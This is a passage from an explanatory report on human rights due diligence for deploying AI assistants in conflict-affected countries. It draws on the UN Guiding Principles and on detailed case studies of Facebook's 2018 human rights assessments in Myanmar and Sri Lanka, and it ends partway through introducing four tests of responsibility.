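# Human rights due diligence for releasing AI assistants in fragile and conflict-affected countries

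## What human rights due diligence is and why fragile states need more of it

Human rights due diligence is a company's continuing process of identifying, preventing, tracking and reporting its effects on human rights. Mining, oil and clothing companies were among the first to adopt it. It is now also expected of companies that offer general-purpose assistants, which are AI systems that answer open-ended requests on almost any subject and may act for the user. The process matters most in countries that are at war or have weak institutions, because a bad answer can do more harm there and fewer courts, newspapers and regulators are able to catch the mistake.

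In an invented example, an assistant will become available in three weeks inside a messaging app in a country whose army is fighting an insurgency in the north. One company, the developer, trained the model. Another, the deployer, owns the app and will offer the assistant in it. Most adults with a phone rely on the app for family news, market prices and reports of which roads are open. The assistant answers well in the national language but badly in the main language of the north. From the first day, people will ask it whether a checkpoint is safe, who shelled a village and how to dress a wound, and some of them will be soldiers or militiamen. The rightsholders (people whose rights may be affected) include both users and many people who will never use the assistant, such as a villager it falsely identifies as an informer.

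### The Guiding Principles and the four steps

Most companies, governments and campaigners start from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*. John Ruggie, a political scientist and the UN's special representative on the subject, wrote them after six years of research and consultation, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in June 2011. They are not a treaty. In *The corporate responsibility to respect human rights*, the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) describes them as elaborating what existing standards imply for states and businesses, without being legally binding themselves. National laws have since drawn on them, and in 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, applied the same approach to AI.

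The Principles rest on three pillars. States have a duty to protect people from abuse by others, including companies, through laws, policing and courts. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to people's rights and addressing any harm in which the company is involved. People whose rights a company has harmed must have access to remedy, through a court or another channel that can order or arrange correction, an apology, compensation or a change of practice.

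In the invented country, two of those pillars are already failing. The state is a party to the war, its police may be among the abusers, and the courts in the north have closed. Under the Principles, the company keeps its full responsibility whether or not the state does its part. It does not take on the state's duties, such as policing the north, but it does have to know what its own product will do there, and it cannot treat the silence of local regulators as evidence that all is well.

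To meet this responsibility a company needs a public policy commitment, a way of providing remedy and, between the two, due diligence. The Principles divide due diligence into four steps:

1. **Assess.** The company identifies the harm its activities do or could do to people. It draws on human rights expertise and consults the people who may be affected. The commentary to the Principles lists market entry and product launch among the moments that call for a new assessment, along with rising social tensions.
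2. **Act on the findings.** Someone with authority and a budget has to change the product, the contract or the date of release.
3. **Track.** The company checks whether its response worked, using indicators and feedback from outside as well as inside.
4. **Communicate.** It accounts for what it did in enough detail for outsiders to judge the response, without exposing people who gave it information.

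The steps repeat for as long as the product is in use. A human rights impact assessment (HRIA), a study of how a product, policy or presence affects people's rights in a given place, is part of the first step. Even an excellent HRIA can change nothing if the company never takes the second step. The best-known examples in technology, the assessments of Facebook's effects in Myanmar and Sri Lanka, began years after people there had started using the product. Altiorem's *Guiding principles on business and human rights* notes in its summary that due diligence should start as early as possible in the development of a new activity. Three weeks before launch, the developer in the invented case has probably signed its contract with the app's owner and lost its best chance to write safeguards into it.

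### Severity, involvement and leverage

A company cannot address every possible harm at once, so under the Principles it should start with the most severe harms and those that could not be remedied after a delay. Severity depends on scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and how far it can be remedied. A harm can be severe without rating high on all three. If the assistant wrongly tells one family that a road is clear of mines, the harm affects few people but could kill them. If it exposes the phone numbers of 200,000 displaced people, the harm to each person may be modest, but the scope is very large and nobody can make the numbers secret again.

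Human rights due diligence assesses harm to the rightsholder and gives severity more weight than likelihood. A company's risk register, by contrast, typically multiplies the likelihood of an event by its cost to the company, so a rare killing in a small market can rank below a frequent billing error in a large one.

What the company then owes depends on how it is involved. The Principles recognise three forms of involvement, and OHCHR has illustrated them with examples from ordinary business:

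- A company *causes* a harm when its own conduct is enough to produce it. A restaurant that routinely discriminates against customers of one race causes discrimination. It must stop, and it must provide remedy.
- A company *contributes* to a harm when its conduct helps or encourages someone else to do it. An internet company that gives user data to a government, which then uses the data to trace and prosecute dissidents, contributes to the abuse. It must end its own part, press the government over the rest, and take part in the remedy.
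- A company is *directly linked* to a harm when a business partner does it in connection with the company's products or services and the company itself has not contributed. A clothing brand is directly linked to child labour if its supplier, in breach of contract, passes embroidery to children working at home. It must try to prevent or reduce the harm. It need not provide the remedy itself, though it may choose to.

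A company owes remedy for harm it contributes to, but remedy is optional if the company is only directly linked to the harm. The line between the two is not fixed. A brand that learns about the children and keeps placing the same orders at the same price has a weak claim to be only directly linked.

Leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. In the invented case, the developer has plenty of leverage over the app's owner. For example, it can make access to the model conditional on storing conversations only briefly, or on adding a switch that turns off certain answers in the north. It has almost no leverage over the army. A company that lacks leverage should try to build some, for example by acting together with competitors or by offering its partner training and incentives. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the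 harm that leaving would do. Withdrawing an assistant from a war zone, for example, may protect some people from bad answers but deprive others of the only first-aid advice they can get.

### Heightened due diligence

The Principles call for deeper due diligence where the danger is greater, and conflict raises the risk of the gravest abuses. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, explained what this means in practice in a 2020 report to the General Assembly. The report, *Business, human rights and conflict-affected regions*, sets out steps for states and companies in conflict and post-conflict settings, centred on heightened due diligence and access to remedy. QUNO (2020), the Quaker office at the UN, summarised its main message as a need for heightened action throughout the conflict cycle. This means companies still need to take extra care after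 a ceasefire.

The obligation can arise before fighting starts. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights described warning signs that should trigger deeper due diligence, including a build-up of weapons, emergency laws, hate speech against particular groups and bans on channels of communication. An AI assistant's developer could monitor most of these remotely.

Two years later the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the Working Group turned the idea into a manual for companies. UNDP's *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (2022) describes how a company can identify and address its effects on both people and conflict. The process is "heightened" because it covers effects on conflict, which ordinary due diligence would miss even with more staff and interviews. UNDP's *Business and human rights in conflict* describes the guide as combining human rights due diligence with conflict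 sensitivity, a practice that aid agencies developed after finding that well-intentioned deliveries of food and money could help sustain a war.

A company uses ordinary risk analysis to identify what the country could do to it, such as seizing its assets, endangering its staff or involving it in a scandal. It uses human rights analysis to identify how it could harm people, and conflict analysis to identify how its presence could affect the balance between the parties and the grievances that set them against each other. For conflict analysis, the Working Group recommends that a company study the root causes and triggers of the tension, map the main actors, their motives and their capacity for violence, and then work out how its own products and relationships affect the tension and the actors.

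In the invented case, a human rights analyst and a conflict analyst can reach very different answers. The human rights analyst notices that the assistant works badly in the northern language, records this as unequal service and gives it a middle rank, below privacy and dangerous medical advice. The conflict analyst learns that suppression of that language was one of the reasons for the uprising. Many northerners will see a popular new service that is fluent only in the army's language as another insult, and insurgent leaders will exploit it. Suppose also that the app's owner sells the assistant bundled with mobile data from a network that a general's family controls. Buying the bundle doesn't violate any individual user's rights, so an analyst checking a list of rights may find nothing, yet the revenue helps one side to keep fighting. UNDP warns that business activities can end up "exacerbating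 tensions, sustaining violence or undermining peace".

UNDP reports that growing numbers of multinationals have begun to accept that their operations are not neutral in a crisis, whatever their intentions, and the example suggests why. A stronger objection than "we take no side" is that the method was developed around businesses with a physical presence. The 2022 guide draws partly on the OECD's guidance on minerals from conflict areas, where a company can trace a sack of ore from a mine to a smelter. An AI assistant may reach a country where its company has no office or local staff and never deliberately decided to enter, because nobody excluded that country from a global launch. The method's questions still apply well enough to assistants, but the trigger for asking them has to be availability to users, since there may be no investment to mark the moment of entry.

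### Which countries count as fragile

A fragile state is, broadly, a country whose institutions cannot reliably protect people or manage conflict. Two organisations publish the most widely used classifications, and both have recently changed them.

Since July 2026 the World Bank has published two lists in place of one (*Fragility, Conflict, and Violence*, 2026). The first covers conflict and includes countries where at least 20 percent of the population lives in districts or provinces with elevated deaths from conflict. For the year from June 2025 to May 2026, 24 countries met that test. The second covers weak institutions and includes countries that are eligible for the Bank's cheapest loans and score below 3.0 on its rating of policies and institutions. A country can be on both lists.

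The OECD treats fragility as a spectrum and defines it as exposure to risk combined with too little capacity in the state, the wider system or communities to manage, absorb or mitigate it. It measures 56 indicators across six dimensions (economic, environmental, human, political, security and societal) for 177 countries and territories, and combines them statistically into one score for each. A score of −1.18 or below means high fragility, and −2.7 or below means extreme fragility. These cut-offs follow natural breaks in the data, so they can move between editions. The current edition, *States of Fragility 2025* (2025), places 43 countries and territories in the high group and 18 in the extreme group. It also stops labelling particular countries "fragile", because many consider the label politically insensitive and binary.

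The World Bank's *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations* classed both Myanmar and Ethiopia under "Conflict". It was the last list to use the old criteria, so the lists that replaced it may classify either country differently. The OECD counts Myanmar among the places with the highest exposure to fragility and among the four countries where fragility has risen most since 2015. It reports that security fragility in Ethiopia also rose over that period, which it attributes to conflict. *The New World Disorder*, from the aid organisation International Rescue Committee (IRC), puts Ethiopia fourth and Myanmar sixth on the IRC's 2026 list of the 20 countries at greatest risk of new or worsening humanitarian emergencies.

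Sri Lanka, by contrast, was absent from the World Bank's last combined list. In AP's *World Bank warns that 39 fragile states are falling further behind* (2025), a World Bank economist names it as a relative success at escaping conflict and fragility. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) records that it rose to upper-middle-income status in July 2026.

A country's presence on one of these lists is good evidence that it needs heightened due diligence, but its absence is poor evidence that it does not, so a company releasing an assistant in Sri Lanka would still have to look for the Working Group's warning signs. The World Bank called its old list "fundamentally backward looking" because it relied on the previous year's deaths and institutional scores, and the new conflict list still relies on past deaths. The Bank now also judges which countries are at risk of conflict in the next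 two or three years, but it keeps those judgements confidential for fear of a self-fulfilling prophecy, so a product team cannot see the information it would most want. The OECD's data are older still, mostly from 2023. The Bank also leaves countries off its conflict list when their violence is criminal rather than political, whereas the UNDP guide applies to armed conflict and "other situations of widespread violence", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UNDP and UN Working Group launch new guide* (2022).

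Fragility and war also do not always occur together. Ukraine was on the World Bank's last combined list under "Conflict", but the OECD rates its overall fragility as medium to low because its institutions have held up through years of invasion. Tuvalu and Kiribati were on the same list for weak institutions, though neither was at war. In 2023, organised violence affected 27 of the 61 countries and territories with high or extreme fragility.

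Low literacy and a low-resource language (one with little digital text or few language tools) are separate conditions from conflict, and a country in conflict doesn't necessarily have either. Nearly all Ukrainian adults can read, and Ukrainian has a large body of digital text. Sri Lanka's civil war ended in 2009 and most of its adults can read, but models have far less Sinhala text to learn from than English. Parts of Ethiopia have all three conditions. Conflict makes an assistant's errors more harmful. A low-resource language makes errors more frequent and safety filters less reliable. Low literacy leads people to use voice and makes it harder for them to check an answer against other sources. In the invented country, the capital is close to a war but has a literate public and a well-supported language, while the north has all three conditions. An assessment that treated the country as a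 single unit would miss this difference.

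## The Myanmar assessment of 2018

In November 2018 Facebook published a human rights impact assessment of its presence in Myanmar. By then the platform had dominated the country's internet for about five years, and the army had driven some 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The assessment's full text is public, so readers can check its critics' claims against it. Several critics were partly wrong about what it contains, though right about what it omitted.

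### A country that came online through Facebook

Decades of military rule had kept Myanmar almost entirely offline. *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the nonprofit consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), reports that in 2009, out of a population of 50 million, not even one person in a hundred owned a smartphone or could go online at home. After Myanmar opened up in 2011 and liberalised its telecoms market, millions of people bought phones, most of which came with Facebook already installed. Shopkeepers commonly set up the accounts too, and customers left without knowing their user names or passwords. By January 2018 Facebook had about 20 million users in Myanmar, as many as there were internet users, but the company had no office, staff or data there.

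Over 90 percent of phones in Myanmar encoded Burmese script with Zawgyi, a local system, rather than Unicode, the international standard. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018), a product policy manager at Facebook, acknowledged that the use of two encodings made harmful posts harder to detect automatically and harder for users to report.

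Local organisations had raised concerns with Facebook since 2012. *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (Latonero and Agarwal, 2021), a discussion paper for Harvard's Carr Center, describes how civil society leaders travelled to the company's California headquarters several times between 2015 and 2017. The leaders compared what was happening on the platform to the radio broadcasts that incited killings in Rwanda. The founder of Phandeeyar, a technology hub in Yangon, said of these warnings: "It couldn't have been presented to them more clearly." Civil society groups then wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, linking messages on the platform to at least three violent incidents. The paper dates the letter to April 2019, but its footnote gives 5 April 2018. The footnote must be right, since someone BSR interviewed in 2018 complained that Facebook had taken real action only after the letter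 attracted attention.

The UN Human Rights Council had set up a fact-finding mission on Myanmar. In March 2018 its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in the crisis (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018). On 27 August the mission released its first findings and named the commander-in-chief and five generals as the main alleged perpetrators. The investigators said people were still inciting hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook (Euronews, 2018). The *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (UN Human Rights Council, 2018) followed on 12 September, and the 444-page *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (UN, 2018) was published five days later.

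The mission recommended prosecuting military leaders for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. It called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate (discussed in Opinio Juris, *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’*, 2018). Officials, military officers and prominent monks had used the platform to share fabricated stories about the Rohingya. The mission did not determine how much violence the posts had caused, and asked for an independent investigation.

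It also recommended that social media platforms use international human rights law as the basis for moderating content, according to the text reproduced in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*. It called on them to carry out in-depth human rights impact assessments of their products, policies and operations before entering any new market, especially one with volatile ethnic or religious tensions.

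Latonero and Agarwal argue that a baseline assessment, made before Facebook began operating in Myanmar, would have exposed the danger. It was already publicly known that the government used the law against its critics and refused to give the Rohingya citizenship. In a 2012 report on the growth potential of Myanmar's telecoms market, quoted by Latonero and Agarwal, the consultancy Deloitte warned investors of civil unrest and corruption. Since commercial analysts could identify these risks to companies, Facebook could also have identified the risks to people in Myanmar.

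### How BSR carried out the assessment

BSR carried out the assessment from May to September 2018. Its staff went to Myanmar twice, once to take part in discussions that Facebook ran and once independently. They consulted around 60 people, including human rights defenders, local and international organisations, technology start-ups, government representatives and foreign investors. They also interviewed Facebook employees and reviewed company documents. Facebook paid for the work and commented on it before it was final, but BSR kept editorial control.

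For safety reasons, BSR did not identify the people it consulted, so readers cannot tell whether any of them were Rohingya. It reported no visit to Bangladesh, where more Rohingya by then lived than in Myanmar.

BSR started work in May, about three months before the UN mission released its first findings. These dates do not support Latonero and Agarwal's statement that Facebook commissioned the study after UN investigators had found that genocide took place. Facebook was more likely reacting to Darusman's remarks in March, the open letter in April and the press coverage of both. BSR did receive the mission's August report before finishing the study, and cited it.

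BSR rated each risk on six factors: the three that make up severity, plus likelihood over the next five years, attribution (how closely Facebook was connected to the harm) and leverage. It arrived at seven priority rights:

| Right | Main risks or opportunities | Facebook's involvement, according to BSR |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Hate speech, incitement, coordination of violence | Directly linked |
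| Privacy | Exposure of personal details, hacking, state surveillance | Linked |
| Expression, assembly and association | Mistaken removals, state censorship, self-censorship | Contributes through mistaken removals; linked to state censorship |
| Children's rights | Exploitation, trafficking, harmful content | Linked |
| Nondiscrimination | Harassment and falsehoods aimed at protected groups | Linked |
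| Standard of living | Opportunities from online trade and payments | Would contribute to the benefit |
| Access to culture | Opportunities from better content and digital literacy | Would contribute to the benefit |

BSR gave security its most serious ratings. Many people were at risk, the harm could be fatal, and deleting a post could not undo an injury. BSR judged the likelihood high because these harms had already occurred and were continuing. Most of the people it consulted worried more about violence than about Facebook removing too much content. One said they differed from international free-speech campaigners because "our proximity to offline harm is much greater".

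BSR made 29 recommendations in *Facebook's Role in Myanmar*, by Douek's (2018) count. It asked Facebook to adopt a stand-alone human rights policy, make senior decision-makers accountable for it and assess other high-risk markets. For Myanmar, it recommended building a team that understood the country's languages and politics, and eventually basing a few of its members there. It asked Facebook to lower the threshold for acting on misinformation that could lead to violence, and to fund the local groups that were helping it find dangerous posts. One interviewee said it felt as if Facebook had "outsourced the job to us". BSR also wanted the company to publish enforcement figures for Myanmar, explore ways to preserve removed posts as evidence, support the move to Unicode and prepare for the 2020 election.

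BSR's recommendation on Facebook's definition of terrorism shows what conflict analysis adds. Facebook defined a terrorist organisation as a non-governmental group that used premeditated violence to intimidate people or governments. BSR pointed out that this could lead Facebook to remove posts by officially recognised ethnic armed groups and by people exposing abuses, and advised Facebook to narrow the definition. The definition looked neutral in California, but it favoured one side of Myanmar's civil wars because it could never apply to the national army, which was part of the state.

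### Directly linked, or contributing?

BSR's most important finding was that Facebook "does not cause or contribute to these risks via its own actions", where "these risks" are those to life and physical security. Users wrote the posts, which broke Facebook's rules. On this reasoning, the users did the harm, and Facebook was directly linked to it because they did it on its platform.

The finding matters because a company that is only directly linked to a harm can choose whether to provide remedy. BSR therefore advised Facebook to cooperate with investigators, preserve evidence and tell victims about any remedy that became available. It said it was not recommending that Facebook itself provide access to remedy.

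The category also fits social media awkwardly, because in the Principles a company is linked to harm through a business relationship. BSR's definition listed products, services, operations "or business relationships", so it can include harm by ordinary users. This extension may be sensible, but it means BSR was adapting the standard as well as applying it.

John Ruggie, who wrote the Principles, disagreed with the finding within two weeks of publication. In *Facebook in the Rest of the World*, Ruggie (2018) accepted that a platform can unwittingly get a case badly wrong once or twice without contributing to the harm. But he argued that the attribution of "contribution" is inescapable if the company persistently refuses to make substantial changes. By then it knows how others are using its product to promote violence, and its decision to carry on is its own conduct. He listed Egypt, India,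 the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Ukraine as other countries where Facebook had received credible warnings and not responded.

Facebook was slow to act for so long, with lives at risk, that its slowness is hard to tell apart from refusal. People had been warning the company for six years, and some had done so in person in the three years before the expulsions of August 2017. Facebook could still dispute the word "refusal", because five of the six managers Ruggie quoted admitted to slowness and the company had begun to act during 2018. By August it had 60 Myanmar-language experts reviewing content, and it banned 20 individuals and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief.

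BSR and Ruggie disagree partly because they considered different periods. BSR rated harms that might happen over the following five years, while Ruggie judged what Facebook had done since the warnings began. Facebook may have contributed to the violence of 2017 but, after the changes of 2018, be only linked to later harm. BSR never had to consider this possibility, because its tables contain no separate judgement about the past. This is a serious omission under the Principles, because a company's duty of remedy concerns harm that has already happened.

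BSR was also inconsistent about what counts as Facebook's own action. It says that Facebook contributes to a violation of free expression when it deletes a legitimate post by mistake, so Latonero and Agarwal are wrong to write that BSR found no contribution to any harm. It also says that Facebook will have contributed to a better standard of living when it builds a marketplace or a payment system. Yet BSR treats the user as the only one who acted when Facebook's software selects a hateful post for the top of somebody's feed. If deleting a post and building a marketplace are Facebook's own conduct, then so is ranking. The defence that users wrote the words is even weaker for an AI assistant, which writes the text itself.

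### What the assessment left out

Latonero and Agarwal's main criticisms are that BSR did not discuss the role of the News Feed algorithm and did not mention the decades of abuse against the Rohingya.

Facebook's News Feed ranks the posts that each user sees. Latonero and Agarwal write that it uses data on people's behaviour to predict which posts will hold their attention or draw likes, comments and shares, and gives those posts priority. This helps Facebook sell advertising, but it can also spread sensational falsehoods further.

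BSR's product overview describes the News Feed as "algorithmically ranked" and "individualized for each person". BSR noted that Facebook made misinformation less prominent there, suggested labelling news sources, and recommended that Facebook study how hate speech spread in Myanmar and act on the results. But it never asked whether the ranking had made matters worse. Most of the security risks in its tables are that somebody may post harmful content and Facebook may fail to discover and remove it. When the problem is described this way, the solution is always better moderation, and the design of the product is not considered.

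The evidence that ranking mattered in Myanmar was incomplete in 2018. Douek cited Adam Mosseri, who had run the News Feed team, acknowledging that the company's incentives around sensational headlines could help to spread hatred and propaganda. His acknowledgement was about the product in general and does not show how much ranking added to the hatred of the Rohingya. The evidence is still incomplete. Human Rights Myanmar (*A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar*, 2026) tried to measure amplification but gave up after months of monitoring, mainly because the platforms gave outsiders too little data. BSR had interviewed Facebook's staff and read its documents, so it was in a much better position to ask how much ranking contributed.

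The criticism about the Rohingya is also overstated but right in substance. BSR named them twice in its main text, once as one of the minorities denied citizenship and once when reporting the UN mission's finding that people had used Facebook to spread anti-Rohingya sentiment. It also discussed a law on birth spacing that critics feared would be used against Muslims, and it referred readers to reports by the UN, Human Rights Watch and others for the wider human rights situation. But it never described the Rohingya's flight to Bangladesh. Its table on nondiscrimination lists women, children, ethnic minorities and political activists as facing greater risks, but does not name the Rohingya.

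Latonero and Agarwal argue that any assessment in Myanmar should begin with the treatment of the Rohingya, because under the Principles companies should deal with the most severe harms first. An assessor who started there would have had to find out who was attacking the Rohingya on Facebook, how far those posts travelled and what the company had known at the time. BSR started from a list of rights and a population of 20 million users, which may not have included most of the victims of 2017, and those questions did not arise.

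An earlier commentary, Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar*, points out that the Principles require companies to "identify and assess" harms, whereas BSR set out to "identify and prioritize" them. This change arguably allowed BSR to avoid assessing the harm already done. The commentary also says, wrongly, that BSR failed to consider whether Facebook was directly linked to the violence. Direct linkage was BSR's main finding on security.

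BSR stated that the study was not an audit, a fact-finding mission on violations or an assessment of human rights in the country as a whole. Judging how well Facebook had put its policies into practice was also outside its scope. BSR explained in *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* that it had wanted to ask what could protect people in future rather than repeat what was already known.

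This is a fair answer to part of the criticism. The UN mission had far more time and access to victims, and BSR could not have improved on its account of the atrocities. The answer does not work for the News Feed, because nobody outside Facebook knew what the ranking system had done in Myanmar. It is also impossible to recommend the right changes without knowing which parts of the product had failed.

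### What Facebook did afterwards

Facebook's public response was blunter than the assessment. Warofka wrote that BSR had concluded that, before 2018, "we weren't doing enough" to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. BSR had reported this mainly as the view of the people it interviewed and of Facebook itself. News outlets treated the publication as an admission of fault, and many readers probably believed that the assessors had been more critical of the company than they were.

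Facebook moved quickly on moderation. By November 2018 it had hired 99 of the 100 Myanmar-language reviewers it had promised for the end of the year. It had also started removing misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence and stopped offering Zawgyi as an interface language to new users. In the third quarter of 2018 it took action on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar. It found 63 percent of these before any user reported them, up from 13 percent at the end of 2017.

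That percentage is a share of the posts that Facebook acted on, so it excludes hate speech that neither the company's systems nor its users noticed. It shows that Facebook was relying less on victims to report abuse, but not how much abuse remained.

The recommendations on governance and accountability took longer. In November 2018 Facebook was "looking into" a separate human rights policy, and it adopted one in March 2021. It kept data from the accounts it had removed, and announced in August 2020 that it had begun giving the data to the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which collects evidence for prosecutions. It also commissioned assessments for Sri Lanka, Indonesia and Cambodia. None of the changes announced in 2018 involved re-examining the business model, where Ruggie had said change must begin.

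In February 2021 the army seized power. Within days it ordered telecoms operators to block Facebook, and later that month Facebook banned the armed forces from its platforms. BSR had rated a block as less likely than other restrictions because the government depended on Facebook, but had warned that the authorities might retaliate if the company seriously damaged the army's interests. It had also advised Facebook to prepare for several scenarios, including one in which the military tried to increase its power. The coup weakened the local organisations that many of BSR's recommendations relied on. Many of these groups closed or turned to other work, and funding for monitoring fell.

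As a result, there has been little independent evidence of how well the reforms lasted. The best recent test is by Human Rights Myanmar, which monitored Facebook from August 2025 to July 2026 and identified 232 posts that, in its judgement, international law would allow or require a state to restrict. More than half of them targeted the Rohingya. The researchers watched each post for a month, reported those that were still visible and then appealed against every rejection:

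| Stage | Posts still visible | Share of the original 232 |
|---|---|---|
| After one month without intervention | 100 | 43% |
| After the researchers' reports | 97 | 42% |
| After their appeals | 84 | 36% |

The sample is not representative, and some users may have deleted their own posts. The researchers also left out the most dangerous posts, which they reported immediately. Even so, reporting a post achieved very little. Facebook rejected most of the reports after exactly 96 or 120 hours, so the researchers suspected that some had expired in a queue without anyone examining them.

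Facebook still publishes its enforcement figures only as worldwide totals, so there is no regular report on Myanmar of the kind BSR recommended. This has become more important since January 2025, when Zuckerberg announced a policy of "more speech and fewer mistakes". Worldwide deletions for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. Human Rights Myanmar could not establish how much the new policy affected Myanmar, and Facebook has not published enough for outsiders to know whether it studied the likely effects there before making the change.

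In December 2021, Rohingya refugees filed a class action in California seeking more than 150 billion dollars from Meta, formerly Facebook, and lawyers in Britain gave notice of a parallel claim. Because US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, the claimants based their case on the product's design, including the algorithms that they said had amplified hatred. BSR did not examine that design. A court in such a case applies national law, not the Guiding Principles, so BSR's finding of direct linkage does not determine whether Meta is liable.

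Proceedings over the 2017 atrocities also continue at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, and the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals. Neither court can therefore order Meta to compensate anyone. Individual executives could still be prosecuted under international law, however. As Opinio Juris pointed out, the tribunal for Rwanda convicted executives of RTLM, a radio station that broadcast hatred before and during the Rwandan genocide.

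## The Sri Lanka assessment of 2018

In the same year as the Myanmar assessment, Facebook commissioned the consultancy Article One to study its effects in Sri Lanka, where mobs had attacked Muslims around the city of Kandy in March. *Assessing the Human Rights Impact of the Facebook Platform in Sri Lanka* (2018) was more critical of the company than BSR had been. Facebook did not publish the findings until May 2020, and then only in summary.

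### The violence around Kandy

About three-quarters of Sri Lankans are Sinhalese, most of them Buddhist, and just over 9 percent are Muslim. The Human Rights Commission of Sri Lanka's *Report of the Inquiry into Violent Events in Digana and Environs* (2025) gives the fullest official account of the 2018 riots. On 22 February 2018 a lorry clipped the mirror of a three-wheeled taxi. The taxi's passengers followed the lorry driver and beat him, and police arrested four Muslim men. The driver, H.G. Kumarasinghe, who was Sinhalese, died on 3 March, and the next night a mob burned shops near his village.

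By 10 March police had recorded attacks on 20 mosques and 578 incidents of property damage, over 90 percent of which affected Muslim owners. HRCSL lists three deaths and 27 injuries, whereas Facebook later reported two deaths and ten injuries. The death tolls probably differ because HRCSL included Kumarasinghe, who died before the riots. The other two were a young Muslim man who died of carbon monoxide poisoning in a burning shop, and a Sinhalese man killed by a grenade that he or someone close to him was apparently carrying. HRCSL concluded that organised groups had planned the attacks. The mobs had petrol bombs and knew which shops Muslims owned, and the area with the most incidents was 35 kilometres from Kumarasinghe's home.

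False rumours had already led to violence elsewhere. In late February a mob in the eastern town of Ampara attacked Muslim businesses and a mosque after hearing that a Muslim restaurant was mixing sterilisation pills into the food of Sinhalese customers. According to BuzzFeed News' *We Had To Stop Facebook*, people forced the owner to "confess" on video. Fortune (2018) described a related false story on Facebook that police had seized 23,000 such pills from a Muslim pharmacist. A government laboratory found no drugs in the restaurant's food, and medical experts said nobody could be sterilised this way. HRCSL observed that the correction received far less publicity than the rumour.

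The two episodes soon merged online. In *Where Countries Are Tinderboxes and Facebook Is a Match*, Taub and Fisher (2018) described how Kumarasinghe's relatives read on Facebook that his attackers were part of a Muslim plot to wipe out the Buddhist majority. Other people falsely claimed that the four suspects were out on bail. On 7 March, three broken windows at a Buddhist temple led to a false story that a mob had murdered its chief monk, who was ill in bed.

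The material also spread outside Facebook, as two television stations broadcast footage of the beating on 5 March and a newspaper repeated the false story about bail. HRCSL also warned against treating social media as a root cause, since one of the worst episodes of anti-Muslim violence in Sri Lanka took place in 1915.

### Too few reviewers, then a block

Hardly anyone outside Sri Lanka speaks Sinhala, and Facebook employed few people who could read it. Officials and campaigners told BuzzFeed News that in March 2018 the company had two Sinhala-speaking moderators, both abroad, for a country with about six million users. Facebook did not confirm the number of moderators. In a June interview carried by Daily FT (*Facebook staff to learn Sinhala insults after Sri Lanka riots*, 2018), its spokeswoman said "We did make mistakes and we were slow", but declined to say how many Sinhala speakers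 it employed in the country.

During the riots, a user reported a Sinhala post that called for the killing of all Muslims, including children. Facebook replied six days later that the post broke no rule. Thirteen Sri Lankan groups cited this case in the Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Open letter to Facebook* (2018) and asked how many people reviewed Sinhala posts. Meanwhile, Facebook briefly suspended the account of Jeevanee Kariyawasam, a lawyer who had complained that it was not blocking people who incited violence (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Sanjana Hattotuwa, a researcher at the Centre for Policy Alternatives, said that recognising the anti-Muslim posts he had studied in 2014 "didn't require a nuanced understanding of language"; a literal translation would have been enough.

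On 7 March the government blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and other services. It restored Facebook on 15 March after talks with the company (Aneez and Sirilal, 2018, *Sri Lanka lifts ban on Facebook imposed after spasm of communal violence*). Recorded incidents fell from 254 on 7 March to four the next day, but the government had also declared an emergency, reimposed a curfew and sent in more troops, so the fall does not show that the block worked. One researcher found that Facebook use stayed roughly level during the block because people evaded it with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The block made it harder for families to reach each other, but the Human Rights Commission of Sri Lanka found that people affected by the violence had welcomed it at the time.

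Facebook responded to the block within days by sending its most senior delegation yet to meet officials, without inviting or informing civil society groups. The telecommunications minister said that Facebook had agreed to take reports of hate speech from contacts in two government bodies. This could speed up removals, but it would also give influence over moderation to a state that many Muslims did not trust to protect them. In their letter, the 13 groups warned that the government might use such an arrangement to suppress dissent.

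### How Article One assessed Facebook

When Facebook announced the results, Sissons and Warofka explained in *An Update on Facebook's Human Rights Work in Asia* that the company had paid for the assessment and Article One had kept editorial control. The assessors made two field trips, in the weeks of 13 August and 3 September 2018. They interviewed 29 civil society organisations and other experts, spoke to Facebook employees, and observed focus groups that Facebook ran with 150 regular users.

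The focus groups reached more people, but they were a weak way to learn about the riots. Facebook's own staff led the discussions, which may have made participants less frank, and the groups included only Facebook users. A Muslim shopkeeper without an account could still lose his shop because of a post, and Article One had to rely on the civil society interviews to learn about people like him. The summary does not give the number of Muslims or Kandy residents consulted.

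Article One organised its findings by group: religious minorities, women, children, LGBTQ+ people and human rights defenders. This made it hard to overlook the people in greatest danger, a mistake BSR had made when it worked from a list of rights. It also brought out harms unrelated to the riots, such as men sharing intimate images of women without consent, adults grooming children, and users outing gay people. Yet most of those Article One consulted, including local human rights advocates, defended Facebook and considered it valuable to the country if the company managed it properly. LGBTQ+ people and women with home businesses had few alternatives to Facebook.

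### Four tests of responsibility

To decide how Facebook was involved in these harms, Article One used guidance that OHCHR had written in 2017 for BankTrack, an organisation that had asked when a bank shares responsibility for harm done by its clients. Like a social network, a bank provides a useful service that someone else may use to do harm. Article One took four tests from the guidance:

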